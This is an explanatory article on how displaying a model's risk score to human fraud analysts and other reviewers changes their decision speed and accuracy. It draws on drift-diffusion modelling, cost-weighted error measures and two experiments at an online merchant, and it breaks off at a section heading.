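# How showing reviewers a risk score changes the speed and accuracy of high-volume screening

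## The review queue, the risk score and what is measured

Banks, online shops, content platforms and public agencies receive far more cases than their staff can examine one by one. Many use a statistical model to give every case a risk score, a number that ranks how likely it is to be fraud, a loan default, a rule violation or another problem they screen for. Software decides the clear cases from the score alone. People decide the rest, usually with the score shown beside the evidence, and their employers expect the score to make them faster with no loss of accuracy. A shorter decision time does not show whether a reviewer is quicker because the score is good evidence or because she relies on it and checks less.

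Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, studied one such queue at a large online merchant, which they do not name. A random forest, a model that pools the output of many decision trees, gives each card payment a score from 0 to 1000. The merchant's system automatically approves payments that score under 500, which make up 82.1% of transactions, and rejects those above 617, another 3.2%. The scores in between form the review band, and those payments go to human fraud analysts. By subtraction the band holds 14.7% of transactions. (The merchant's own rules of thumb also send the analysts some payments from outside the band, 6.2% of the dataset.)

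An analyst who opens a case sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the location of the buyer's internet address, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the payment, reject it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who investigates further or contacts the customer. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) describes a similar split between automatic approval, human review and automatic blocking as the normal way for financial institutions to use a fraud score.

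The merchant's analysts took part in two experiments, one by Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) in *How can I choose an explainer?* and the later one by Amarasinghe and colleagues. Seeing the score made the analysts decide faster in both, but their accuracy fell in the first and rose in the second. To interpret these results, readers need to know which cases the analysts see and what "accuracy" measures.

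### The cases left for people

The review band is where the model is least certain, and the merchant drew it that way on purpose. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of models that hand doubtful cases to a person, gives the rationale: the model stays cautious where it is unsure, and the organisation still saves time because people step in on only a small number of cases. When the hand-over works, the model is worse on what it passes on than on what it keeps. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) shows this on eye images screened for glaucoma. With several methods that pass on the images about which the model is least certain, accuracy on the remaining images rose as the share passed on grew, so the model was giving away images it would have got wrong. (Models trained specifically to choose what to pass on did this well only at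 first.)

A model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in the band. Suppose, with invented figures, that the merchant's model is right on 99% of payments outside the band and 70% of those inside it, which makes it right on about 95% of all payments. If an analyst is told that the model is 95% accurate, that figure comes mostly from payments outside the band, which she will never review.

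The scale can also mislead reviewers. Jesus and colleagues note that users may read a score near either end as confident and one near the middle as uncertain. Only about 15% of the payments in the merchant's band were fraudulent, so a reviewer who took a score of 560 to mean a 56% chance of fraud would overstate the typical risk in the band nearly fourfold.

The merchant therefore also cannot choose a score for its analysts by testing models alone. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), which deals with content moderation and treats human time as the scarce resource, points out that the model that performs best alone may not be the best one to pair with a person.

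### Counting errors in 1,000 cases

This example uses 1,000 invented payments from the band and the merchant's real base rate of 15%. The base rate is the share of reviewed cases that are truly positive, which here means fraudulent, so there are 150 frauds and 850 harmless payments. Each harmless payment is worth $100, and the frauds average $100. Recall is the share of the 150 frauds that the analysts catch. The false-positive rate is the share of the 850 harmless payments that they wrongly reject. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 payments that they get right.

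The last column gives the cost of the errors, using weights that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose after examining the merchant's data and talking to the analysts. A missed fraud costs three times the transaction's value, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and risks penalties and further fraud. A wrongly rejected transaction costs 0.8 times its value, because the merchant has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose later purchases are worth three times the current one.

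| Way of reviewing | Frauds caught | Harmless payments rejected | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Average missed fraud | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 85.0% | 0% | 0% | $100 | $45,000 |
| Analysts without the score | 75 | 85 | 84.0% | 50% | 10% | $100 | $29,300 |
| With the score, missing larger frauds | 75 | 85 | 84.0% | 50% | 10% | $140 | $38,300 |
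| With the score, rejecting less | 63 | 40 | 87.3% | 42% | 4.7% | $100 | $29,300 |

When fraud is uncommon, high accuracy comes mostly from approving cases. Approving everything takes no time and catches no fraud, but it is 85% accurate. The analysts working without the risk score are one percentage point less accurate, although they stop half the fraud and cut the cost of errors by about a third.

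Accuracy also changes with the mix of cases. Jesus and colleagues resampled their payments so that half were fraudulent, which meant that guessing, or approving everything, scored 50%. If the analysts in the table's second row reviewed such a sample with the same recall and false-positive rate, their accuracy would drop from 84% to 70%, though they would be exactly as good at the job. The mix does not affect recall or the false-positive rate because each has a fixed denominator, the number of frauds or of harmless payments in the sample. Jesus and colleagues preferred them to precision (the share of rejected payments that really were fraudulent) partly for that reason, since precision's denominator depends on how many payments the analysts reject.

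Recall and the false-positive rate need to be interpreted together. If both fall, the analysts may only have become more reluctant to reject payments. If recall rises while the false-positive rate falls, they have become better at telling fraud from harmless payments. This ability is called discrimination, and it is separate from any general tendency to approve or reject.

The table omits escalation, which can badly distort the timing. Amarasinghe and colleagues count an escalated payment as correctly decided and add 600 seconds for the senior analyst's work. If analysts escalate 50 payments in 1,000, this adds 30 seconds to the average decision time. If the score makes them sure enough to escalate only 20, the average falls by 18 seconds even though nobody reads any case faster, and 30 payments no longer get a second review. Decision times are therefore hard to interpret without knowing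 whether they include the time later spent on escalated cases.

An override is a human decision that goes against the one the score favors, such as approving a payment at 612 or rejecting one at 505. Scores in the middle of the band hardly favor either decision. An override can be right or wrong, depending on the facts of the case. If the payment at 612 comes from a regular customer who has just moved house, it is a wrong-score case, meaning that the score favors the wrong decision, and an analyst who reads the account history should override it. If analysts rarely override, the score may be excellent or they may have stopped reading the cases, and their errors on wrong-score cases help to distinguish these two explanations.

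### Three meanings of "outcomes unchanged"

Managers who introduce a score often want to hear that reviewers got faster and outcomes stayed the same. "Outcomes stayed the same" can mean the same decisions, the same error rates, or the same cost or harm.

The strictest reading is "same decisions", meaning that every payment gets the verdict it would have got without the score. Errors and their cost are then unchanged too, so any time saved is a pure gain. Managers can rarely confirm this in a working queue, because nobody reviews the same payment both with and without the score. They can see the share rejected, but that is much weaker evidence. Without the score, the analysts reject 160 payments, 75 of them fraudulent. If they rejected 160 with the score and only 60 were fraudulent, the rejection rate would be the same, but recall would have fallen from 50% to 40%.

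Losses can rise while error rates stay the same. The second and third rows of the table have identical recall, false-positive rate and accuracy, but the merchant loses $9,000 more in the third because the missed frauds are larger. For this reason, Deng reports the fraudulent share of automatically approved payments by both number and value.

The reverse happens in the last row, where analysts miss 12 more frauds and wrongly reject 45 fewer customers than those without the score. Accuracy is 3.3 points higher and recall is eight points lower, but the total cost is the same at the weights above. That result depends on weights that nobody knows exactly. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried valuing a missed fraud at one to six times the payment. Reviewing with the score, as in the last row, costs less than reviewing without it if the multiple is one, and more if it is six.

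Their own cost measure, Percent Dollar Regret, divides the cost of the errors by the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned. They value a harmless payment at four times its amount, once for the sale and three times for the customer's future business, so perfect decisions on the 1,000 invented payments would earn $340,000. The errors cost $29,300, which is a regret of 8.6%.

All of this assumes that someone knows which payments were fraudulent. Deng points out that this often becomes known late, through disputes, chargebacks (payments the card company reverses) and investigations, and that the decision to accept or reject a payment affects what can be learned. A rejected payment produces no chargeback, so if it was harmless, the merchant may never find out.

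### Anchoring, reduced deliberation and automation bias

Three terms cover the ways a score can mislead reviewers. They mean different things, but authors use them loosely and sometimes interchangeably.

Anchoring means giving the score more weight than its accuracy warrants, so that the reviewer's judgement stays too close to the score. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate in view. The AI estimate weighed nearly as much in the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. A common measure in this research is the weight of advice, (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final answer. An expert who starts at 30%, sees advice of 50% and settles on 40% has a weight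 of 0.5.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret their result as evidence of anchoring, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. They also note that giving about half the weight to well-meant, independent advice is generally rational, and their experts performed better overall with the AI. Moving towards the advice is a bias only when people move further than the advice justifies. This is even harder to judge in a review queue, because an analyst who sees the score from the start never records an initial estimate.

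Reduced deliberation means gathering or weighing less case evidence before deciding. For example, an analyst sees a score of 505, near the approval line, and approves the payment without opening the card history. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the medical version, in which clinicians accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, reportedly most of all when the system calls a case normal. Skipping the card history saves time and does no harm if it would not have changed the decision, but the analyst cannot know this about a particular payment without looking.

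Automation bias means following automated advice, or failing to act without it, when the available evidence points the other way. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. Correct advice cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. Some participants acted on false warnings. Others let real errors through because no warning appeared, missing 28.7% more of them than people without the software. Reviewers in a payment queue could similarly treat a low score as a reason not to check. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

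The EU's AI Act uses the term "automation bias" more broadly, for a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*), which also covers anchoring. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires that the people overseeing them be able to stay aware of this tendency and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

The distinctions matter for speed because an analyst can read every line of a case and still anchor on the score, in which case she saves no time and makes worse decisions. She can also skip half the evidence without becoming less accurate.

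### Where the evidence comes from

Explaining why a score speeds up review requires decision times, the correct answer for each case, and enough cases with wrong scores to see how reviewers respond to them. Hardly any study has all three and real stakes. Experiments with professional fraud analysts and content moderators come close to the working task, but the merchant had only three fraud analysts, all of whom took part. Laboratory researchers can deliberately give wrong advice, delay advice or set a time limit, but their participants usually do not do the job professionally. Field studies in lending and on child-protection hotlines show what happens when decisions have consequences, and one lending trial found that the score made committees slower. Studies of breast-cancer screening add reading times from clinical practice. Theory helps identify which pattern of times and errors each explanation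 predicts.

Few public figures are available from ordinary fraud queues, even for how long a review takes. *PixSim* (2026), an open-source simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes a median of six minutes per case because its developers had no public source to calibrate the figure. They warn that every result about analyst capacity depends on this assumption and on their figures for review accuracy, which are also uncalibrated.

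## Why a score can shorten a decision: better evidence, a head start or less checking

The drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of choices between two answers, represents better evidence, a head start from the score and a lower standard of proof as three separate quantities. Each affects errors as well as decision time, so researchers can use the model to work out what might explain a gain in speed.

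### How the model works

The drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a running tally. Each piece of evidence moves the tally towards one answer or the other, some pieces mislead, and the person decides when the tally reaches a limit on either side. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) traces the first use of this approach to the Second World War, when Barnard and Wald independently developed the sequential probability ratio test. The test takes observations until they support one of two hypotheses strongly enough, and no other method with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of this test, so it describes the fastest way to reach a given accuracy.

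Three quantities describe the reviewer. The drift, v, is the average speed at which evidence moves the tally towards the correct answer, high in a clear case and low in a murky one. The starting point, z, is where the tally stands before she reads anything. The bar, a, is how far from zero the tally must go: she is right if it reaches +a first and wrong if it reaches −a first. With random noise of one unit, her chance of being right, P, and her mean time, T, are

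P = (1 − exp(−2v(z + a))) / (1 − exp(−4va))

T = (a(2P − 1) − z) / v

Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give both formulas in an equivalent form. The second is the average distance the tally moves divided by its speed. The tally ends at +a in a share P of cases and at −a in the rest, so its average end point is a(2P − 1). Subtracting the starting point z gives the average distance.

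A reviewer with a = 1, v = 0.6 and no score (so z = 0) is right on 76.9% of cases and takes an average of 0.895 units of time per case. The unit is arbitrary, so only the comparisons below matter.

### Three ways to save time

If the score acts as further evidence throughout the review, a correct score raises the drift, which is the average rate at which evidence builds toward the right decision. A wrong score lowers it, because it conflicts with the other evidence the reviewer reads. If the score is right often enough, she becomes faster and more accurate overall, but she makes more errors and takes longer on cases where the score is wrong.

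With a head start, the reviewer sees the score first, and her tally of evidence starts partway towards the score's answer. She then needs less evidence to agree with the score and more to override it. This saves her time, but her overall accuracy can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how far the starting point moves and how good the score is.

The score may also make a reviewer settle for less evidence, because she feels that the model has already checked the payment. She then stops reading sooner, whichever way the evidence points, so she decides every case faster and her accuracy falls equally whether the score is right or wrong.

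The table applies each route to the same reviewer. Every row uses a weak score that is right on 58.9% of cases, except the last, where the score is right half the time.

| Effect of the score | Accuracy | Mean time | Accuracy when the score is right | Accuracy when the score is wrong | Mean time when the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score shown | 76.9% | 0.895 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 0.895 |
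| Adds evidence (v is 0.9 or 0.3) | 77.1% | 0.868 | 85.8% | 64.6% | 0.971 |
| Lowers the bar (a = 0.944) | 75.6% | 0.807 | 75.6% | 75.6% | 0.807 |
| Head start of 0.3 | 76.9% | 0.806 | 86.9% | 62.5% | 0.917 |
| Head start of 0.6 | 72.5% | 0.572 | 93.9% | 41.9% | 0.731 |
| Head start of 0.3, worthless score | 74.7% | 0.823 | 86.9% | 62.5% | 0.917 |

The lower bar and the smaller head start both cut her time by 10%, but only the lower bar reduces her accuracy. The larger head start cuts her time by 36% and lowers her accuracy by more than four points. Even a score no better than a coin toss cuts her time by 8%, because a tally that starts nearer to either limit has less far to go, but it also lowers her accuracy by about two points.

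Response times on cases where the score is wrong can help separate the routes if correct answers and errors are timed separately. With a head start of 0.3, Srivastava and colleagues' formulas give an average time of 1.06 units for correct overrides and 0.68 for errors. If the score instead acts on the drift or lowers the bar, the two averages are equal. However, in real data, random variation in the drift or starting point from one decision to the next also makes errors faster or slower than correct answers, as Boag, Innes and colleagues (2025) note in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling*.

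The routes can combine, and a head start from a wrong score lowers accuracy more when the bar is low. If the head start stays at 0.3 and the bar drops from 1 to 0.7, accuracy hardly changes when the score is right (from 86.9% to 85.9%) but falls from 62.5% to 46.9% when the score is wrong. This would explain why people disagree less often with wrong AI predictions under a tight time limit, a finding cited in *What's the Difference?* (2026).

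### Warranted weight and anchoring

A head start of 0.3 leaves accuracy untouched because it is exactly what the score deserves. If the score is right with probability s, and its errors are independent of what the reviewer then reads, the correct shift is

z = ln(s / (1 − s)) / 2v

Bogacz and colleagues credit this rule to Edwards, who published it in 1965. For s = 0.589, the logarithm is 0.36, and dividing it by 1.2 gives 0.3.

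*Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) proves in an appendix that an ideal observer's probability of being right depends on the bar and the noise, not on the initial belief. In this example, a tally that reaches the bar represents odds of 3.3 to 1, or a 76.9% chance of being right. A reviewer who gives the score its correct weight always stops at those odds, but she has less to read before reaching them.

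She could instead use some of the score's benefit to improve her accuracy. With a shift of half the size, she would be right on 77.4% of cases and save 3% of her time. Bogacz and colleagues report Link's proof that this half-shift gives the fewest errors for a fixed bar. Or she could keep the full shift and raise the bar to about 1.055, which would make her right on 78.0% of cases while taking as long as she did without the score. So when a manager sees faster decisions and unchanged accuracy, the reviewer may be acting rationally and using all of the score's benefit to decide faster.

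Anchoring is a larger shift than the score's accuracy warrants. The reviewer in the table's fifth row shifts by 0.6, which would be correct for a score that is right 67.3% of the time, but hers is right only 58.9% of the time. She saves 36% of her time and her accuracy falls to 72.5%, whereas the same shift with the more accurate score would save 39% and leave her accuracy at 76.9%. The two time savings are too similar to show which score she had.

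Accuracy can also stay the same while the errors shift to different cases. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer makes about 231 errors with or without the warranted head start. Showing the score raises errors from 95 to 154 on the 411 cases where the score is wrong and lowers them from 136 to 77 on the other 589. The merchant loses more money as a result if the frauds that the model tends to miss are large.

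This complicates the use of wrong-score cases as a test. A reviewer who weighs the score perfectly is right on only 62.5% of them, so a drop in accuracy there is not proof of anchoring. The drop has to be larger than the score's quality justifies. Bogacz and colleagues reproduce a formula of Link's for estimating a starting point from choices alone. If p is her accuracy when the score is right and q her accuracy when it is wrong, it becomes

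2vz = ½ ln( q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)) )

The smaller head start gives 0.36, which is what the score warrants, and the larger one gives 0.72. The formula assumes that the score affects only the starting point. It gives 0.32 for the reviewer in the table's second row, even though that reviewer has no head start.

A simpler check is to compare how often a reviewer is right when she overrides the score and when she follows it. With the warranted shift, she is right 76.9% of the time in both cases. The anchored reviewer overrides only when the case against the score is very strong, so 82.6% of her overrides are right, compared with 69.8% of the decisions in which she follows it. A reviewer who ignores the score is right on 69.8% of the decisions that go against it and 82.6% of those that agree with it.

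People do not always overshoot. Bogacz and colleagues compared the theory with three laboratory experiments in which one answer was correct more often than the other. Participants' estimated starting points were closer to Edwards's rule than to the half-sized shift, but the difference was statistically significant in only one experiment.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who either accept or reject each piece of advice. In that model, a general tendency to accept advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person and can make them worse when the person is more accurate. The account of warranted weight given here differs because the reviewer can give the score partial weight. She therefore gains by using the score in the table even though it is much less accurate than she is, but she would do worse if she simply followed it.

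The example also treats the two answers as equally likely before the score appears, but 85% of payments in the merchant's review band are harmless. With a drift of 0.6, Edwards's rule converts that base rate into a head start of 1.45 towards approval. An analyst content to be 76.9% sure would set her bar at 1, which the head start already exceeds, so she would approve every payment without opening it. She should not do this, because missing fraud costs more than rejecting a harmless payment, and she therefore needs more evidence to approve than to reject.

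### A score made from the same evidence

Edwards's rule works only if the score adds information that the rest of the case does not contain. The sequential test has the same requirement, because Bogacz and colleagues multiply the strength of successive observations on the assumption that the observations are independent. A fraud score often fails this requirement because the model uses many of the fields that the analyst also reads.

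Suppose a score is high only because the billing and shipping addresses differ, and this mismatch doubles the odds of fraud. An analyst who starts at even odds and counts the score and the mismatch as separate evidence arrives at four to one, or an 80% chance of fraud. She has anchored on the score by counting the mismatch twice. The correct odds are two to one, or 67%.

A redundant score can still be a legitimate way to save a reviewer effort. She can read it as a summary of the address fields, instead of reading the fields themselves, and lose little. Her decisions may also improve, since a model fitted to many past payments may weigh those fields better than she would. But the score adds nothing on matters the model has no data about. If she spends less time on those too, the decision loses information that only she could add.

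Overlap also affects the errors, because a fraudster's ordinary-looking details are likely to mislead both the model and the analyst. She would therefore do badly on many of the cases where the score is wrong, even without seeing it, though the table assumes that she would be right on 76.9% of them. In practice, the fair comparison is with reviewers who see the same cases without a score.

### A score that makes reviewers easier to judge

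Reviewers may also change their behaviour because managers can compare their decisions with the score. If an analyst approves a payment despite a risk score of 612 and it turns out to be fraudulent, the override is on record and someone may ask her to explain it. She might respond by demanding more evidence in every case, which would make her slower and more accurate. Or she might start each case leaning towards the score, however good or bad it is, because nobody will blame her for following it.

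Neither response depends on the score containing any information. The lending trial in which committees became slower shows an incentive effect of this kind. A reviewer's situation, as well as her reasoning, can therefore make her decisions faster or slower.

### Models fitted to people with automated advice

Researchers have fitted models of this family to people working with automated advice, but disagree about which quantity the advice changes. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues asked 24 people to judge whether pairs of aircraft would come too close. Each person made 2,400 decisions, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. The researchers used a related model, the linear ballistic accumulator, which keeps a separate tally for each answer and chooses the answer whose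 tally reaches a threshold first.

Correct advice raised accuracy from 89% to 94% but saved no time. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 89% to 73%, and when people answered correctly despite it, they took 2.48 seconds instead of 2.02. In the fitted model, advice mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer it opposed. The researchers also tested a version in which the recommendation moved the threshold, which in their model is equivalent to a head start, and found no support for it.

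Their participants had strong reasons not to rely on the aid, because they knew it made mistakes and wrongly accepting its advice cost them nine times as much of their bonus as wrongly rejecting it. Strickland and colleagues expect that people might rely on advice more directly if they knew the aid was better than they were, or if the penalty for wrongly following it was small. The aid's failures were also random, whereas a real risk score tends to fail on particular kinds of case. The later study *Automated decision aids* used the same kind of task and again found that people took longer to answer correctly when the advice was wrong. An aid that was right 75% of the time changed choices and response times less than one that was right 95% of the time, as a rational use of advice would require.

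van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, did find a head start. In two online experiments, each with 46 participants, people agreed or disagreed with advice on whether an X-ray showed a fracture. The advice was right on 60% to 67% of images, and the label above it attributed it to an AI or to other people. In the first experiment, participants needed less evidence to agree than to disagree. They also set slightly higher thresholds for advice labelled as AI and answered 90 milliseconds more slowly, which van Maanen and colleagues interpret as caution.

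The evidence for a head start is weaker than the evidence for caution. Their best-fitting models let the threshold depend on whether the advice was correct, which participants could not know before looking at the image. Strickland and colleagues ruled out thresholds that depend on the true answer because that would be circular. In the second X-ray experiment, participants were also estimated to need more evidence to agree with correct advice than to disagree with it, the opposite of a head start. Because every image came with advice, the experiments cannot show whether advice saves time.

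Other recent work bears less directly on this question. *A race to belief* (2025) fits a similar model to choices between AI and human informants. People favoured the AI on questions of knowledge and humans on social ones. In the fitted model, drift explained this preference, and the starting point was nearly neutral. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) argues that automation bias is a shift in the starting point and proposes measuring it with drift-diffusion models, but reports no fit.

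A drift effect does not prove that people are using advice badly. Edwards's rule is optimal when all cases are equally hard, but Bogacz and colleagues point out that when difficulty varies, the best decision-maker adjusts the drift as well as the starting point. Cases in a review queue vary in difficulty, so reviewers who rely on a score only as much as is warranted could still show changes in both.

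### Decisions that last minutes

Psychologists built these models for choices that take a second or two, but an analyst may spend minutes on a payment. According to Boag and colleagues, the standard versions assume that evidence of constant strength builds up without interruption until it produces one response, and that the bar for responding stays fixed during the decision. An analyst's work breaks most of these assumptions. She chooses which screen to open next, may go back to an earlier one, and can escalate the payment as a third option. She also spends time loading pages and typing, and a score could shorten that time without changing her judgement.

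In the underlying mathematics, decision time is the number of observations, and seconds matter only because each observation takes time. Bogacz and colleagues cite an experiment by Myung and Busemeyer in which people read medical test results one at a time until they chose a diagnosis, and decision time was the number of tests they read. Participants learned to require close to the best amount of evidence before deciding, but only after hundreds of trials with feedback. Fraud analysts get late and patchy feedback, so they have much less chance to do the same.

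Counting steps also works when people search for evidence themselves. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants trying to pick out a hostile ship took an average of 15.85 steps with an automated aid and 20.01 without it, and they were more accurate with it. Either better evidence or a modest head start from a good aid would produce that result, and only the trials with wrong advice could distinguish between them.

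The general argument requires only that reviewers collect evidence piece by piece and stop when they have enough. It does not depend on the table's percentages, which are not forecasts for a fraud team. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found something like the hidden shift the argument predicts, in decisions of about half a minute. People who received an AI recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, against 48.5 seconds for people whose AI support was organised around hypotheses. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than a control group did. Those who worked through hypotheses showed no significant shift.

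## Experiments with professional fraud analysts

The two fraud experiments timed the merchant's three analysts with and without the risk score, on past payments from the review band whose outcome the merchant already knew. Jesus and colleagues ran the one published in 2021. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran the one published in 2022, because they thought the earlier design differed from the analysts' real job in ways that could change the answer. (The teams overlap, and Jesus is an author of both papers.)

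In each experiment, the analysts first saw only the payment details, then the details with the score, and finally the details with the score and an explanation of it. No analyst saw the same payment twice.

Jesus and colleagues drew 1,300 payments from November 2019 and balanced them so that about half were fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 without the risk score, 200 with it and 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. They could only approve or reject each payment. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real fraud rate of 15%, used about 500 payments in each condition and also let the analysts escalate payments.

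| | 2021, no score | 2021, score | 2022, no score | 2022, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time (seconds) | 59.5 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 51.3 |
| Accuracy | 62.0% | 51.0% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Recall | 35.9% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| False-positive rate | 15.7% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Payments rejected | 25% | 22% | 22% | 17% |
| Payments escalated | not allowed | not allowed | 5.9% | 2.2% |

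### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues found that the analysts decided 25% faster when they could see the score (p < 0.01). Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, to about chance level. The evidence for that fall is weaker, because its p-value of 0.08 is significant only at the team's threshold of 0.10, not at the more common 0.05. The changes in recall and the false-positive rate were not significant separately.

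Part of the fall in accuracy also comes from the mix of payments. The published rates match 92 frauds among 200 payments without the score and 104 among 196 with it, so the share of fraud rose from 46% to 53%. These analysts missed most frauds, so the higher share of fraud lowered their accuracy by itself. If half the payments in both samples had been fraudulent, the same recall and false-positive rates would have given accuracies of 60.1% and 52.7%, a fall of about seven points. A rough test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.09, before any correction for the number of comparisons Jesus and colleagues made.

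The researchers had expected the score to bring the analysts' decisions closer together. To check, they gave all three analysts some of the same payments. On average, pairs of analysts agreed on 76.7% of these payments without the score and 63.3% with it. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, fell from 0.41 to −0.02.

The drop in agreement looks large but is based on very few payments. The percentages are consistent with a shared set of 20 payments in each condition, with the three analysts split on 7 without the score and 11 with it. Four more split decisions could easily be chance, particularly as the two sets contained different payments. Jesus and colleagues attribute the drop to the small set and to the analysts calling 77% of payments legitimate, which makes kappa very sensitive to a few disagreements about fraud.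 The result also doesn't support the anchoring explanation, because if all three analysts had anchored strongly on the score, they should have agreed more often.

### The 2022 experiment and the cost of errors

In 2022, analysts again decided faster when they saw the score, and this time their accuracy rose by 5.6 points (p = 0.03). The following counts match the published percentages and can be used to check where the gain came from.

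| Decision | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 355, of which 37 fraudulent | 404, of which 38 fraudulent |
| Rejected | 111, of which 32 fraudulent | 85, of which 34 fraudulent |
| Escalated | 29, of which 3 fraudulent | 11, of which 3 fraudulent |

The analysts wrongly rejected 79 harmless payments without the score and 51 with it. They approved almost the same number of frauds. Nearly all of the improvement therefore went to honest customers, and the merchant caught no more fraud than before. (With the score the analysts were still slightly less accurate than someone who approved everything.)

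Percent Dollar Regret, described earlier, measures how much such an improvement is worth. Rejecting a harmless $100 payment costs $80, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. The regret is the total cost as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

Some of the assumptions behind these weights have better support than others. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that a customer's later purchases over several years would be worth three times the payment, based on customers in the merchant's data coming back an average of 2.3 times within a year. They could not tell from the data how often a customer whose card the merchant rejects pays another way, so they assumed half the time. They based the penalty for missed fraud on conversations with the analysts.

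The weights also imply that rejecting a payment is better than approving it when 3p exceeds 0.8(1 − p), where p is the chance of fraud. This happens when p is above 21%, so an analyst who follows this rule will reject many payments that are probably harmless.

If every payment in the experiment had been worth $100, the errors would have cost $17,420 without the score and $15,480 with it. With the score, the analysts wrongly rejected 28 fewer customers, which would have saved $2,240, but they missed one more fraud, which would have cost $300. Regret would have fallen from 10.3% to 9.1%. With the real payment values, it fell from 9.5% to 8.9%, which was not a significant difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried many other combinations of weights, and none produced a significant difference in regret between any two conditions.

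The cost may have changed even though the difference was not significant. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which reanalyses the 2022 data, gives a 90% confidence interval of 6.8% to 11.2% for the analysts' regret with the score. Recall is just as uncertain. With 72 frauds in one sample and 75 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the change in recall runs from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 17.

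### Where the saved time came from

The average decision time in 2022 fell by 27.9 seconds, from 79.2 to 51.3. These figures include more than the time analysts spent looking at the screen. In their appendix, Amarasinghe and colleagues list the 600-second escalation penalty among the values needed to calculate decision time. They acknowledge that the drop in escalations contributed significantly to the gain in speed, but they do not separate its effect from any change in screen time.

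Without the score, the analysts escalated 29 of 495 payments, which added an average of 35.2 seconds per payment across the whole sample. With the score, they escalated 11 of 500, which added 13.2 seconds. Fewer escalations therefore account for 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. The analysts' own time per payment fell from about 44 seconds to 38, or 14%.

The headline figure depends mostly on the assumption that an escalation takes a senior analyst 600 seconds. The team estimated this time from discussions with the analysts, and no senior analyst reviewed any of these payments for the experiment. The score would have saved an average of 72 seconds per payment if an escalation took half an hour, the longest alternative the team listed, and 6 seconds if it took no time.

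Amarasinghe and colleagues also fitted a regression that allows for differences between the analysts and in payment value. It gives the same saving of 27.9 seconds (p = 0.001), but it includes the penalty too, so it cannot show whether 6 seconds of reviewing time is more than noise.

A manager might reasonably care about both parts, since the merchant saves money when a payment never goes to a senior analyst. But the earlier distinction between better evidence, a head start and less checking is about how the analyst reads a case, and only the 6 seconds are relevant to that.

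### Fewer escalations: better judgement or unearned confidence?

An analyst who sees a risk score might escalate fewer cases because the score helps her decide doubtful ones correctly, or because it makes her overconfident.

The error rates suggest that the score helped the analysts judge payments better. Without it, they decided 466 payments themselves and got 116 (25%) wrong. With it, they decided 489 and got 89 (18%) wrong. If the score had only made them more willing to decide doubtful payments, their error rate should have risen.

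The escalated payments support the same conclusion. Without the score, 3 of the 29 payments that analysts escalated were fraudulent, a slightly lower share than in the whole sample, so choosing at random would have found fraud about as often. With the score, 3 of 11 were fraudulent. In the data from Martin and colleagues, 15 of 43 escalated payments were fraudulent when analysts saw the score with one of the three standard kinds of explanation. Across all these conditions, a third of escalated payments were fraudulent when the score was visible, compared with a tenth when it was not. Analysts with the score seem to have escalated fewer harmless payments while still escalating fraudulent ones, although the numbers are small.

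The analysts also rated their confidence after each decision. They gave the top rating 12% of the time without the score, 24% with it, and between 27% and 36% when Amarasinghe and colleagues added explanations, which did not improve the decisions. They reported much less confidence when the explanations were random or irrelevant, but they did not escalate more often. Their reported confidence therefore did not reliably indicate how accurate they were or how they handled doubtful payments.

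The analysts still got fewer second opinions when they could see the score, because they sent 18 fewer payments to a senior colleague. Reviewing 18 more would have taken the colleague three hours, at 600 seconds each. It would have corrected about three errors if those payments were typical, and more if the analysts chose them well. Whether that is worth three hours of senior time depends on the size of the payments. Amarasinghe and colleagues also assume that the senior analyst is always right.

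### Why accuracy fell in one experiment and rose in the other

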